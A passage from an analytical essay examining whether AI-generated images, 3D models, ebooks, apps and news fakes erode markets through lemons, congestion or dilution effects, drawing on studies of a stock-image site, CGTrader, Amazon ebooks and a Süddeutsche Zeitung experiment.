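| Selection matters little (β = 0.2), before AI | 31 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| The same, after AI | 31 | 5.8 | 3.8 |
| Selection matters a lot (β = 1), before AI | 55 | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| The same, after AI | 79 | 14.8 | 9.8 |

When selection matters little, total sales fall by a quarter. When it matters a lot, the larger catalogue attracts enough extra buyers to raise total sales, even though the average picture is worse. Sellers of non-AI pictures lose sales in both cases.

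Goldberg and Lam describe the shrinking market as a "market for lemons effect", but it is closer to congestion, because buyers in the model see a picture before they pay for it. Like Akerlof's buyers, though, they rely on average quality. They use it to decide whether to search the catalogue, so poor pictures can keep them away from good ones.

### What happened when the image site admitted AI

In December 2022, the site announced that it would accept AI images, and the policy took effect six months later. The site still barred AI images that show real brands or illustrate news, mainly because of copyright concerns. Goldberg and Lam could therefore compare search terms such as "tennis ball", where AI images could now appear, with brand names such as Starbucks, where they could not. They collected about 3.3 million images by 62,000 artists under 1,841 search terms, 395 of them for brands.

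Their method, difference-in-differences, takes the change in the markets that admitted AI and subtracts the change over the same months in those that did not. If monthly uploads doubled in the first group and stayed level in the second, the estimated effect of AI would be a doubling. This removes anything that affected the whole site equally, such as a general rise in demand, but it assumes that the two groups would have moved together without AI. They did move together fairly closely before the announcement, although buyers had been taking 82% of new images in branded markets and only 24% in the others.

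Goldberg presented newer estimates in May 2026, which the abstract of his talk in the Ryan Institute's *AI & Innovation Speaker Series* (2026) gives.

| Change caused by admitting AI | 2025 estimate | 2026 estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New images per month | +119% | +136% |
| Active artists | +89% | +47% |
| New non-AI images | −20% | −15% |
| Active non-AI artists | −22% | −29% |
| Total sales | +48% | +82% |
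| Sales of non-AI images | −32% | −28% |

The 2025 percentages are conversions of the paper's logarithmic estimates. *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* (Waikar, 2025) gives increases of 78% for images and 39% for sales, but those are the unconverted estimates, which understate the rise.

Buyers seem to have bought AI images about as readily as other images. New images as a whole became 4.8 percentage points less likely to sell, from an average of 34%, and the drop for non-AI images alone was slightly larger, at 5.6 points.

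The size of the gain in total sales is much less certain than the loss to human artists. Goldberg and Lam could see whether an image had ever sold, but not when or how often, and their main estimate assumes that every sale happened in the month of publication. When they spread the sales over later months, in line with a sample they checked twice, the estimated gain in total sales fell from 48% to 13%, while the estimated loss of non-AI sales hardly changed.

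Quality also rose slightly by their measure. They trained a program on images from before the policy to predict from an image's content whether it would sell. New images scored 0.45 points higher than they would have without AI, on an average of 49.4%. The measure is imperfect because the program gives higher scores to images that resemble past sellers and may overlook a malformed hand. The site's own quality ranking also improved, and the 2026 estimates, which use new measures, put the improvement at 10% overall and 2% for non-AI images.

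The 2025 version also reports an increase in variety. AI images tended to be of kinds that earlier pictures had not covered, though many similar images then crowded those kinds too. The 2026 abstract casts more doubt on this benefit, describing AI production as heavily concentrated in a few kinds of picture, which may limit its value to buyers, while human artists moved into niches.

The site's rules probably explain much of these results. The site checks every submission for technical quality and rejects repetitive ones, so buyers never saw the worst submissions. One poster on a sellers' forum claimed that AI accounted for 85 to 90% of the million items added each week, and that the site had hired many moderators to cope. Quality would probably not improve in the same way at a shop that lists whatever people upload.

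### Which artists left the image site

The artists who left the image site seem to have been mostly the weaker ones, since the average quality of new non-AI images rose after they had gone. Ordinary competition would have this effect, whereas in Akerlof's used-car market the best cars disappear first. Competition may not fully explain the departures, though, because sales among the remaining non-AI artists became more concentrated. Goldberg and Lam take this as a sign that some of those who left had a substantial share of the market.

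The timing is also evidence against a lemons effect. In the six months between the policy's announcement and its start, the number of active non-AI artists fell by 16% and their output by 14%. Buyers could hardly have lost trust in stock images because of AI pictures the site did not yet accept. The artists were presumably reacting to expected competition or to a policy they disliked. One complained on a forum that an AI "artist" could easily generate a hundred images, and asked how anyone could compete.

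Non-AI output fell by 17% in markets that mainly show people and by 23% in the others. Pictures of people need a signed release from the person shown, and Goldberg and Lam suggest that this requirement gives photographers an advantage that AI sellers find difficult to copy. The effect of market size is harder to interpret. Non-AI output fell by 13% in small markets, compared with 25% in large ones, but the chance that a new non-AI image would sell fell further in small markets, which Goldberg and Lam describe in their abstract as particularly at risk.

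Some evidence suggests that buyers had trouble finding good human work. New non-AI images got better, but the non-AI images people bought did not detectably improve. Goldberg and Lam think the number of AI images made the better non-AI images hard to find. However, the difference between the two estimates could be due to chance. Goldberg and Lam also had no record of which images each buyer looked at, which they would need to test properly for congestion.

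*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) found that illustrators on Pixiv, an art-sharing site, cut their uploads most if they drew characters that AI users had taken up heavily, such as those of Pokémon. Illustrators with more exposure to AI also avoided search tags common on AI images and drew a wider range of characters. Changing tags affects only where people come across a picture, so at least part of the response was an attempt to avoid competing with AI images in search.

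### AI models on CGTrader

CGTrader is an online marketplace with more than two million 3D models, the digital objects used in games, films and 3D printing. According to its *3D Model Market Trends 2026* (2026), AI-made models accounted for 17.6% of uploads, 2.6% of purchases and 1.1% of revenue from June 2025 to May 2026.

The comparison is unfair to the AI models, although CGTrader presents the gap as a clear rejection of them. Uploads are new items, while purchases come from the whole catalogue, which designers have been filling since 2011. *'Buyers aren't yet opening their wallets'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the site began accepting AI models only about a year before August 2026. CGTrader also reports that the number of listings grew by 18.5%. If that refers to the whole catalogue, and the catalogue held few AI models at the start, they made up less than 3% of it at the end and sold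 roughly in proportion to their numbers. A fair test would compare AI and human-made models uploaded in the same month, but CGTrader has not published one.

The AI share of purchases rose from about 1% to 3.5% over the year, while the AI share of uploads went from 14.8% to 24.1% in the latest month. Because AI models accumulated in the catalogue all year, their share of purchases would have risen even if buyers' preferences had not changed. CGTrader, however, describes a gradual shift driven by price.

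The evidence for a difference in price is stronger. AI models made up 2.6% of purchases but only 1.1% of revenue, so their average sale price was about 42% of that of other models. They may have been simpler objects, or sellers may have charged less because the models cost so little to make.

CGTrader's survey suggests that poor quality is the main reason. Among buyers of ordinary 3D models, 20% said they had tried AI and found it not good enough, 7% used it only with heavy editing, and 5% said it worked well. If those were all the buyers who had tried it, about one in six was satisfied. Among buyers of models for 3D printing, 4% said AI worked well and about 72% had not adopted it. 404 Media's *AI Generated 3D Models Flood Market* attributes the answers about ordinary models to people who had bought AI models, but CGTrader says only that they had "tried AI", which could mean they had used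 a generator on their own computer. CGTrader also does not say how many people answered.

The company stands to gain from these figures because its income depends on designers continuing to upload good work. In the post announcing the report, also called *3D Model Market Trends 2026* (2026), it assured them that "human-made work won". But it also has interests in AI. It is developing an AI modelling workflow with the Chinese technology company Tencent, and Thacker (2025) reported that it runs its own generative AI tool. CGTrader's *Can my models still be licensed for AI training* explains that it also negotiates deals with companies that want 3D models as training data. These interests probably make it less likely to exaggerate buyers' dislike of AI, but nobody outside the company can check the sales records.

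### Whether buyers can see which items are AI-made

Both marketplaces tell buyers which items are AI-made. The image site requires artists to label any picture made even partly with AI, shows the label to buyers and lets them filter by it. Staff and software look for undeclared AI, and an artist caught lying loses the account and every image in it. Prices are the same for all images, so artists gain little by lying.

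CGTrader's marks are newer and may be less useful. Its *2025 Review* announced that each model's page now clearly shows whether the maker used AI. This stops buyers from paying for an AI model by accident, but it does not shorten their search unless they can also see the mark, or filter by it, in the list of results.

Another 3D-model site, Cults, went further after its human designers lost visibility. Co-founder Hugo Fromont told All3DP (*Thingiverse gave AI models the boot*) that AI uploads had "somewhat flooded" the designers' work. The site now hides models flagged as AI unless shoppers ask to see them. This directly reduces crowding in search, and it would make little sense if the only problem were that buyers had stopped trusting 3D models.

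CGTrader's chief executive, Dalia Lašaitė, told 404 Media that ranking matters more because AI uploads are growing faster than AI purchases, and that the company favours models that sell well and get good ratings. This should push most slop down the page, but it may initially do the same to a talented designer's first model, which has no sales or ratings yet.

### Whether human work lost value

Total sales rose, whereas a loss of trust in stock images as a category should have reduced them. The fall in non-AI sales looks like buyers choosing AI images instead. Because the site fixes its prices, a lemons effect could have appeared only as fewer visits or purchases.

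A lemons effect was always unlikely on the image site because buyers can judge almost everything about a picture from the small preview in the search results. In Nelson's terms, a picture's quality is a search quality. Buyers can also scan hundreds of images in a few minutes, which limits the damage from congestion.

On CGTrader, the average price fell by 9.7% over the year. The fall was steepest for the lowest-rated models, while the top-rated ones kept 65.4% of revenue from ordinary 3D models, almost the same share as before. This pattern doesn't fit a lemons market, in which buyers can't tell good models from bad and so pay less for both. AI also can't be the only cause of the lower prices, because more than four in five uploads were not AI-made.

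Good designers may still have earned less, even if their share of revenue stayed the same. Unit sales grew by 5.1%, but if the average price refers to completed sales, total revenue fell by about 5% and, with 18.5% more listings, revenue per listing fell by about a fifth. This dilution can make it harder for designers to earn a living even if buyers' trust doesn't fall.

Faults are harder to see in a 3D model than in a picture. A file for printing needs a surface without gaps and the correct scale, and an attractive preview can hide faults in either until the print fails. A buyer whose prints from AI models have failed may treat the AI mark as a warning and offer less for all AI models, including the sound ones. As long as buyers believed the marks, this lemons effect would be limited to AI models. It would hurt a careful designer who used AI and tested every print, but not a designer who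 worked by hand.

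## Books and apps sold without any sign of AI use

Amazon requires authors who publish their own ebooks to report AI-generated text to the company but, unlike the stock-image site and CGTrader, does not tell shoppers which ebooks are AI-made (Reimers and Waldfogel, *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, 2026). App stores do not normally disclose whether AI wrote an app's code either. Novels are also experience goods, so the ebook market is much closer to Akerlof's used-car market than the image site is. If a lemons effect has begun, readers should be buying less from authors they do not know, and good authors should be publishing less.

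### Three times as many new ebooks

The economists Reimers and Waldfogel used Amazon's search page to count the English-language ebooks released in each month from 2020 to 2025. The count stayed near 100,000 until mid-2022 and passed 300,000 in late 2025. Travel grew most, with nine times as many new books in its busiest month of 2025 as in its busiest month of 2022. Self-help grew fivefold, and literature and fiction by only 30%. US copyright registrations for written works hardly changed between 2020 and 2024, so the surge consisted mostly of self-published ebooks, and a customer in an ordinary bookshop would have noticed little of it.

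They then ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 randomly chosen books through Pangram, a commercial program that detects AI text. Pangram flagged almost none of the books from 2020 to 2022, which suggests that it rarely mistakes human writing for AI text. It flagged 23% of the books from 2023, 34% of those from 2024 and 53% of those from 2025.

Amazon does not publish sales figures, so the two economists measured how much people used a book by how many customers had rated it by April 2026. In an older set of sales estimates, the correlation between ratings and sales was about 0.4 a month after publication and 0.6 after seven months, which is high enough to compare thousands of books but not to judge a single one. Because newer books have had less time to collect ratings, the economists checked each book twice, two months apart, to work out how fast ratings grow at each age. They then projected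 every book's total to six years after release, so most of the total for a book from late 2025 is a forecast.

By this measure, the average new book got worse after 2022, and AI books account for the decline. They had about 6 ratings each, compared with 83 for the other books. Part of that gap is because AI books are newer, but their projected total was still 61% lower than that of other books from the same category and month. Human-written books from 2025 attracted about as much use as those from before ChatGPT.

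Usage is an imperfect measure of quality, because a good novel that nobody hears of scores as badly as slop. Star ratings avoid this problem, and they show a much smaller gap, with AI books averaging 4.2 stars and the others 4.5. However, only people who chose a book rate it, so ratings are of little use for judging the many AI books that nobody opened. Reimers and Waldfogel found a total of 37 ratings for one author who had 456 titles in the January 2026 version of the data.

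### How the hundredth-best book can improve while the average falls

Readers choose which books they read, so a lower average quality need not hurt them. Suppose 1,000 new crime novels appear in a month and AI adds 2,000 more, 1,800 of them poor. The other 200 may include some excellent books or none.

| Invented example | Before AI | AI adds 60 excellent books | AI adds no excellent books |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
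| Excellent novels (worth 10 each) | 50 | 110 | 50 |
| Decent novels (worth 5 each) | 200 | 340 | 400 |
| Poor novels (worth 1 each) | 750 | 2,550 | 2,550 |
| Average value | 2.25 | 1.78 | 1.68 |
| Value of the 100th-best novel | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Value of the 300th-best novel | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The average quality of a month's new novels falls whether AI adds 60 excellent ones or none. If it adds 60, the hundredth-best novel of the month goes from decent to excellent. If it adds none, the hundredth-best is no better than before, but the 300th-best goes from poor to decent.

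Amazon's books show a pattern similar to the one in the last column. In categories where releases grew faster, the 200 most-used books of each month did not detectably improve, but lower-ranked books did. In *The Economics of Book Slop*, a Justified Posteriors podcast episode about the January version, the economist Andrey Fradkin suggested that this may be because AI makes it easier to write a good-enough book but also makes books more alike, which would mean fewer big hits.

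Many of the improved books have few readers. Reimers and Waldfogel estimated in January that the typical book ranked 1,000th in its category and month sells 57 copies in five years. The influx of new books gives more choice to readers who have unusual tastes or have already read the month's 200 best novels, but readers who want only the best gain nothing from it.

Even that reader gains only if she can find the decent books. In the example without new excellent novels, readers who could not tell the novels apart would offer 1.68 for one instead of 2.25, a quarter less. Conversable Economist, an economics blog, likewise calls the wider choice a modest gain if people can ignore the poor output with little effort.

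### How much readers gain

In January, Reimers and Waldfogel put the gain much higher than they do now. They estimated the consumer surplus readers would get if all books came from 2023–2025 instead of 2020–2022. With equal numbers of books, surplus would be 13% lower, because the later books were worse on average. With the actual numbers, 6.7 million later releases against 3.6 million earlier ones, it would be 21% higher. The gain would be 24% if output settled at twice the old level and 53% if it settled at three times that level, so they concluded that AI could raise surplus "by a quarter to a half".

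By May, the estimated gain had shrunk. NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a summary from the research bureau that issues the paper, kept the 13% loss but put the gain at about 5% at actual output and 10% if output tripled. The revised paper then used a different measure, which was how much more surplus each year's new books provided than the human-written ones among them would have provided alone. It put this at 0.4% for 2023, 3.3% for 2024 and 7.2% for 2025. The abstract of the latest version, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), gives no percentage and says that AI books raised surplus "only modestly".

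The 7% figure cannot settle whether slop harms readers, because the method could not have produced a loss. In the simplest form of the model, consumer surplus is proportional to

ln(1 + Σ e^δ),

where δ is a book's average appeal to readers, inferred from how many people use it, and the sum runs over all books on offer. However unappealing a book is, e^δ is positive, so adding the book raises the total. The fuller version that Reimers and Waldfogel use has the same property. It also allows for how readily readers swap one book for another, and the 2025 gain varies from 3% to 10% depending on that assumption.

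The model also leaves out the effect of congestion, which is the time readers spend sorting through poor books. It counts a buyer who left a one-star rating the same as any other user. It also assumes that readers would have valued human-written books equally if the AI books had never appeared, so its estimate would exclude any loss of trust that had already made readers warier of human authors. Use of human-written books has held steady, which suggests that no large loss of trust has happened. Overall, the evidence suggests that AI books have been worth something to readers, though probably not much, before accounting for the time spent avoiding the bad ones.

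### Established authors have not left

The revised paper's yearly totals show how many human-written books appeared. The last column is the number of new ebooks multiplied by the share in which Pangram found no AI text.

| Year | New ebooks | Share with AI text | New ebooks without AI text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 1.29 million | about 0% | 1.29 million |
| 2023 | 1.76 million | 23% | 1.35 million |
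| 2024 | 1.84 million | 34% | 1.22 million |
| 2025 | 3.08 million | 53% | 1.45 million |

The output of human-written books dipped in 2024 but was higher in 2025 than before the influx of AI-generated books. Some of the books counted as human-written may contain AI text that the detector missed or that appears after the first 1,000 words, but there is no sign of the collapse that the fourth premise predicts.

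Reimers and Waldfogel collected all 479,650 ebooks released since 2008 in eight smaller categories, including romantasy, economics and world history. They tracked authors who had published their first book between 2010 and 2022, adjusting for the usual decline in output over a career. These authors' output was stable until mid-2023 and rose from 2024. According to the latest version of the paper, their output of books without AI text stayed level, so the increase came from books with AI text.

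Most established authors have avoided AI. About 10% of their books from 2023 to 2025 contained AI text, compared with more than 40% of newcomers' books, and the authors with the most readers before 2023 used it least. Books with AI text drew 89% fewer projected ratings than human-written books in 2023 and 78% fewer in 2025, but differences between the authors who use AI and those who don't explain most of that gap. When the same author published both kinds, the AI books drew 35% fewer projected ratings in 2023 and 29% fewer in 2025.

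On the stock-image site, by contrast, the number of new non-AI pictures fell after AI images arrived. Book releases may take longer to respond, because a photographer can stop uploading immediately while an author who became discouraged in 2025 may still be finishing a novel she began in 2023. Many self-published authors also earned very little before AI, so a fall in income may not change their plans. The count of releases also doesn't show how many good writers decided never to start.

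### Dilution among self-published novels

An author can stay in the market and still earn less. Suppose 100 novels share $1 million of spending, and two years later 200 novels share $1.2 million. Average revenue per novel has fallen from $10,000 to $6,000, although readers spend more and may trust novels just as much. This is dilution, a term also used in copyright disputes. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a case about training AI on books, the judge suggested that evidence of market dilution could decide whether the training was lawful.

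In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 14,419 novels, nearly all self-published, that went on sale on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. They ran the full text of each through Pangram, an AI-text detector, and obtained daily sales figures up to June 2026 from one of the five largest publishers. Readers were not told whether any of the novels contained AI text.

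| AI text in the novel | Share of novels | Share of sales | Share of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% ("substantial") | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

On average, a novel with substantial AI text sold about half as many copies as one with none. As more novels with substantial AI text came out, their share of each quarter's sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by mid-2026. These figures count only advance orders and the first 90 days on sale, which leaves out sales of older novels, so the share of all fiction sales must be lower.

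Chakrabarty and colleagues report that the number of novels selling at least one copy in a quarter grew 19-fold over the period, while quarterly revenue grew only ninefold. These figures are not strong evidence of dilution, because the sample contains no novel from before 2023. Only about 380 of its 14,419 novels came out in the first quarter, so both figures start close to zero.

Revenue per selling novel fell by about 54% in the sample, but the ageing of the novels could account for all of that fall. In a hypothetical market, authors release 100 novels every quarter, and each sells 100 copies in its first quarter and 20 in every later one. A researcher who starts counting in early 2023, and leaves out older novels, first sees 100 novels selling 10,000 copies. Three years later, she sees 1,300 novels selling 34,000 copies. Total sales have grown 3.4-fold and sales per novel have fallen by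 74%, although authors and readers are behaving exactly as before. The ninefold growth in the real sample is likewise not evidence that readers are spending more or less on fiction, because most of what they bought in early 2023 was older and the sample leaves it out.

A second comparison avoids this problem. Chakrabarty and colleagues compared novels released in 2023 with those released in 2025, counting only each novel's advance sales and first 90 days. Revenue per selling novel fell in six of eight genres. Among novels without any AI text, it fell in seven of the eight, so low-earning AI novels pulling down the average cannot fully explain the decline.

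It is less clear whether AI novels caused the fall. Revenue per novel rose in 2024, when AI text was already spreading, and then dropped. Chakrabarty and colleagues point out that in fantasy, the genre AI reached last and least, revenue per human-written novel rose by 35%, which a general slump in the market would not explain. But fantasy is only one genre out of eight, and growing demand for it could have had the same effect. They call their results associational and say the overall effect on welfare is unclear, since readers may benefit from lower prices and more choice.

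They also find that novels without AI text held 88% of the top 25 places in genres and months where AI novels were rare, and 63% where they were most common. Some of this drop would occur even if readers liked both kinds equally, because AI novels would take more of the top places by being more numerous. The result shows that AI novels compete for readers' attention, but not that readers have come to think less of the human ones.

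The fall in revenue could be consistent with Reimers and Waldfogel's finding that use of human-written books held steady. Their study covers all kinds of books, and their method describes the typical title, which sells very little. Average revenue in genre fiction depends heavily on a few bestsellers, so it can fall if those earn less, even when nothing changes for the typical novel.

### Why the two studies find different amounts of AI text

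Reimers and Waldfogel's yearly figures imply that about 40% of ebooks released in the three years to 2025 contained AI text. Chakrabarty and colleagues report half that share, 20%, although both teams used the same AI detector, Pangram.

Much of the difference comes from the choice of books. AI text is most common in travel and computing books and much less common in romance and general fiction, and Chakrabarty and colleagues studied only fiction. They also excluded every title that had never ranked among Amazon's top 1.5 million, because such titles hardly sell, and this removed much of the slop from their sample. The higher figure therefore better reflects what authors upload, while the lower one is closer to what fiction readers are likely to come across.

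The studies also define an AI book differently. Chakrabarty and colleagues count a novel only if Pangram flags more than a quarter of it. Counting novels with any AI text would raise their share to 37%. Reimers and Waldfogel count a book if Pangram flags any part of a 1,000-word preview. Almost every preview was entirely human or entirely AI, so the low threshold affects their result less than one might expect. But a preview can miss AI text later in the book.

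### More apps, but no more use

Coding agents, AI programs that write and test software on request, have made apps much cheaper to produce. According to the market tracker Sensor Tower, cited in The Information (2026), Apple's App Store gained nearly 600,000 apps in 2025, 30% more than the year before. In the first quarter of 2026 it gained 235,800, 84% more than in the same quarter of 2025.

Dennis Zhang of Washington University in St. Louis has studied app launches since the arrival of the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. He told Rogelberg that, after controlling for other influences, the agents had raised the number of new apps by about 160% by April 2026 from two years before. The number of apps with more than ten reviews dropped significantly. Zhang presents this as slight evidence that apps made with AI are less appealing, but the result is not causal. Newer apps have had less time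 to collect reviews, which would explain some of the drop unless he allowed for it.

He offers two explanations. AI lets inexperienced people publish apps, and those apps may be worse because their makers have a poorer sense of what users want. Or people may value human work, and so dislike and avoid apps that are obviously AI-made. Neither explanation requires people to distrust apps in general.

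Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied four marketplaces: the App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, sharply on the App Store and the Chrome Web Store, less on Google Play and hardly at all on SourceForge. But the total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen on any of the four, and a growing share of new apps fail to find even a modest audience. If the number of new apps doubles and their total use stays the same, the average new app gets half as much use, because more apps are competing for the same amount of attention.

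Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the unused apps are bad or whether people have not yet found them, which would be congestion. They measured use by ratings or downloads, and neither shows whether someone decided against an app because earlier ones were bad. A lemons effect is less likely for apps than for novels, because people can try many apps for free and delete them within a minute. The exception is anything users cannot check for themselves, such as whether an app keeps their data safe.

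### Whether readers have marked down unknown authors

These data firmly support the first premise for books. AI has added a great many new titles, and they are worse on average by every available measure. Some of them also reach readers. By mid-2026, 31% of the novels newly entering the top 25 in Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample had substantial AI text. The fourth premise has failed so far, because human-written output has not fallen.

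The evidence is mixed on the second premise, that buyers cannot tell poor AI output from good work. Even without labels, readers bought fewer copies of AI novels, and fewer again of those with more AI text. Novels with more than 10% AI text got 65% of the sales that their share of titles would predict, and those with more than 50% got 53%. Readers may have noticed weaker writing in the sample pages. But authors who use AI are also more often newcomers without a following, and neither study observed what shoppers looked at. The lower star ratings suggest that some readers noticed the weaker writing only after buying, and dissatisfied reviewers sometimes accuse books of being AI-written. But the most successful AI novel earned $643,000 in a year, and even the publisher Hachette cancelled the horror novel *Shy Girl* only after an outside analysis found it largely AI-generated.

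Prices are also consistent with buyers not knowing which novels are AI-made. Judging by their shares of sales and revenue, novels with substantial AI text cost only about 8% less per copy than novels with none. On CGTrader, where buyers can see an AI mark, AI-generated 3D models sold for about 58% less than others. Novels and 3D models differ too much for a firm conclusion, but Akerlof's model predicts similar prices for products of different quality when buyers can't tell them apart.

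If readers had come to value the whole category less, as the third premise requires, prices should have fallen most where slop was most common. In January, Reimers and Waldfogel found no significant change in prices in the categories where releases grew fastest. This is weaker evidence than it would be for used cars, because about half of the ebooks are in Kindle Unlimited, which lets subscribers read as much as they like for $12 a month. A distrustful subscriber would read someone else instead of paying less for an unknown author.

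Chakrabarty and colleagues found that human-written novels had a smaller lead over AI-written ones in genres where more titles were in Kindle Unlimited. Subscribers who pick a bad novel lose time but no extra money, so they may be more willing to try unknown authors, human or AI. If so, the risk of wasting money still makes readers cautious when they pay for each book. However, the comparison covers only a few genres, which also differ in other ways.

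Dilution can explain the fall in revenue per human-written novel without any loss of trust. Researchers could use the author histories that Reimers and Waldfogel collected to test, at least roughly, whether dilution or lost trust is responsible. They would compare well-known human authors with equally good newcomers, both in categories full of slop and in categories with little of it.

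## Why trust in news falls while demand for a trusted paper rises

Newspaper subscribers know whose work they are paying for, whereas people often buy novels by authors they have never heard of. News can therefore show what happens to a well-known seller when buyers start to doubt the whole category. News is also largely a credence good, because few readers can check a report from another country even after reading it.

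*GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with readers of the Süddeutsche Zeitung (SZ), Germany's largest non-tabloid newspaper. Readers who learned how hard AI fakes are to spot trusted every outlet less, including the SZ, but they visited its website more and cancelled fewer subscriptions. A simple version of the lemons argument predicts the loss of trust, but it also predicts that readers will use every outlet less, which did not happen with the SZ.

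### A quiz that most readers failed

Between 25 February and 9 March 2025, the SZ invited subscribers by email, and 1% of its website's visitors by pop-up window, to take a short quiz. Of the 17,199 people who took it, 16,195 were subscribers. A computer assigned each of them at random to one of two versions. The AI version showed three pairs of pictures and asked, for each pair, whether AI had made the left one, the right one, both or neither. The control version showed similar pictures, all real, and asked which countries they came from.

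People got 28% of the answers right in the AI quiz and 88% in the control quiz. With four options, guessing would give 25%. Only about 2% of the AI group got all three pairs right, and more than a third got none.

Both groups then rated, from 0 to 6, how much of a problem it is that people can now easily create and spread realistic disinformation. The AI group's average was 0.22 points higher, or 0.3 standard deviations (a measure of how much answers vary from person to person). That is a large effect for a short quiz, because most people had already chosen 5 or 6, leaving little room for a higher rating.

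The AI group also reported slightly less trust in all six listed outlets and platforms, from the SZ and the public broadcasters ARD and ZDF to TikTok. Trust in the SZ fell by 0.019 points on a scale from 0 to 3, about what would happen if one reader in fifty lowered their rating by one point.

Campante and colleagues put the fall in trust at 0.1 standard deviations in the abstract of their 2025 working paper, and at 0.05 in the slides they presented in July 2026. The two figures probably measure different things. The abstract seems to describe an index that averages each person's ratings of all the outlets, while the slides seem to describe the typical outlet. In the results on the slides, the index fell by 0.037 points, or about 0.09 standard deviations, and trust in single outlets fell by between 0.04 and 0.07 standard deviations. An average of several ratings varies less between people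 than any one rating does, so the same drop in points is larger when measured in standard deviations.

### More visits and fewer cancellations

The researchers could link the answers of about 6,000 readers, who had consented to the tracking, to their browsing and subscription records (Price, 2025, *AI increases misinformation and the value of trusted news*).

In the three days after the quiz, the AI group made 2.5% more daily visits to the SZ's pages than the control group. Readers averaged 4.7 visits a day, so this is about one extra visit per reader every nine days. Between the sixth and tenth days, the estimated gain fell to 1.4%, which could be chance. Heavy readers accounted for the increase, while the lightest readers came no more often than before. The extra visits went mainly to political and economic news, and visits to sports articles did not rise.

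The effect on subscriptions lasted longer. After five months, the share of subscribers who had stayed was about 1.1 percentage points higher in the AI group, because roughly a third fewer had cancelled. Each group had about 3,000 tracked readers, so the difference is around 35 people. It is unlikely to be due to chance, but the true effect could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 2.1 points. Campante and colleagues value the extra subscriptions at €456,000 a year, an estimate that is just as uncertain.

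The gain in visits faded within about a week, but the gap in subscriptions kept growing, from 0.4 points after two months to about 1.2 after five. Some subscribers may have decided in March to stay and only reached the end of a billing period in the summer. Part of the growth could also be due to chance.

In an interview excerpted in beSpacific's *Trusted news sites may benefit in an internet full of AI-generated fakes*, Campante said he had wondered whether the difficulty of telling real from fake would make people more willing to pay for news they trust. The amount survey respondents said they would pay neither rose nor fell, and the survey was large enough to rule out a drop of much more than 2%. In the worked example, it takes a far larger drop to drive good sellers out.

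### How a less trusted paper can gain readers

Campante and colleagues explain the result with a model in which every outlet's reports contain some noise, meaning errors in either direction, and readers prefer outlets with less of it. AI fakes add an amount Δ to the noise of ordinary outlets. A trustworthy outlet checks its material, so its noise rises by only αΔ, where α is between 0 and 1. Readers trust it less than before because its reports have become less reliable, but its rivals' reports have worsened more. If α is small enough, readers move to the trustworthy outlet.

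In an invented example, readers divide their time between a trusted paper and an ordinary news site in proportion to 1 divided by each outlet's noise. The paper's noise is 1 and the site's is 3, so the paper gets 1 ÷ (1 + 1/3), or 75%, of the reading. AI then raises the site's noise from 3 to 5. In the last column of the table, readers can also skip the news, an option with a fixed weight of 0.5.

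| Situation | Paper's noise | Site's noise | Paper's share of news reading | Paper's share if readers can skip the news |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before AI | 1 | 3 | 75% | 55% |
| Paper has no protection (α = 1) | 3 | 5 | 63% | 32% |
| Paper keeps out most fakes (α = 0.25) | 1.5 | 5 | 77% | 49% |
| Paper keeps out nearly all fakes (α = 0.05) | 1.1 | 5 | 82% | 56% |

If AI harms both outlets equally, the paper loses much of its advantage. It gains a larger share of news reading only if α is below one third, the ratio of its original noise to the site's. Even when α is 0.25 and the paper's share of news reading rises, so many people give up on news that its share of people's time falls from 55% to 49%. Akerlof's buyers could also leave the market by not buying a used car.

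The SZ's readers evidently did not give up on news. It is harder to tell whether they moved to the SZ from other outlets, because the experiment tracked visits only to the SZ. The trust ratings offer some support for the model. Among the tracked readers, trust fell by 0.019 points for the SZ, 0.042 for ARD and ZDF, and 0.045 for the tabloid Bild. Trust in TikTok and X hardly changed, but these readers already had very little trust in either.

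Unlike Akerlof's buyers, these readers know the sellers by name, so the experiment shows that general distrust need not hurt a seller with a strong reputation of its own. It cannot show that honest sellers without one are safe, and the model suggests they aren't. When Campante and colleagues extend the model to let outlets set prices and choose how much to spend on keeping fakes out, the better outlets spend more and can charge more, while less trustworthy ones have to charge less. A new, honest news site would probably have to charge the lower price too, because readers would judge it by the reputation of online news as a whole.

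### How far the result reaches beyond the SZ

About 94% of the participants already subscribed to the SZ, and on average they rated their trust in it at 2.9 out of 3. People who had tried the paper and disliked it were mostly absent. The subscribers had also already paid, so they could keep reading without making a new decision, while someone buying a guidebook has to choose a seller each time.

The quiz is also a poor stand-in for slop, because nobody in the experiment paid for an article and found it worthless. Participants learned that AI pictures could fool them, which is a reason to look for someone who checks pictures. A person who has bought two bad AI-written guidebooks, by contrast, comes to expect bad guidebooks and may look for the information elsewhere. The SZ also ran the quiz itself, so the quiz may have worked partly as an advertisement by suggesting to readers that this paper,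 at least, takes fakes seriously.

In Campante and colleagues' control group, readers who had found their quiz hard behaved no differently afterwards from those who had found it easy. This suggests that people don't read more news simply because failing a quiz makes them feel ignorant. In the AI group, the effects were larger among people who had struggled. Retention rose by 1.6 points among them and by 0.7 among the rest, but that gap could be chance. The trial's registration, *AI Misinformation and Trust in News* (Campante, 2025), did not specify the direction of such differences. It did list trust, browsing and subscriptions as outcomes before the quiz began, which is reassuring because one of the four researchers, Felix Hagemeister, works for the SZ, which has an interest in the result.

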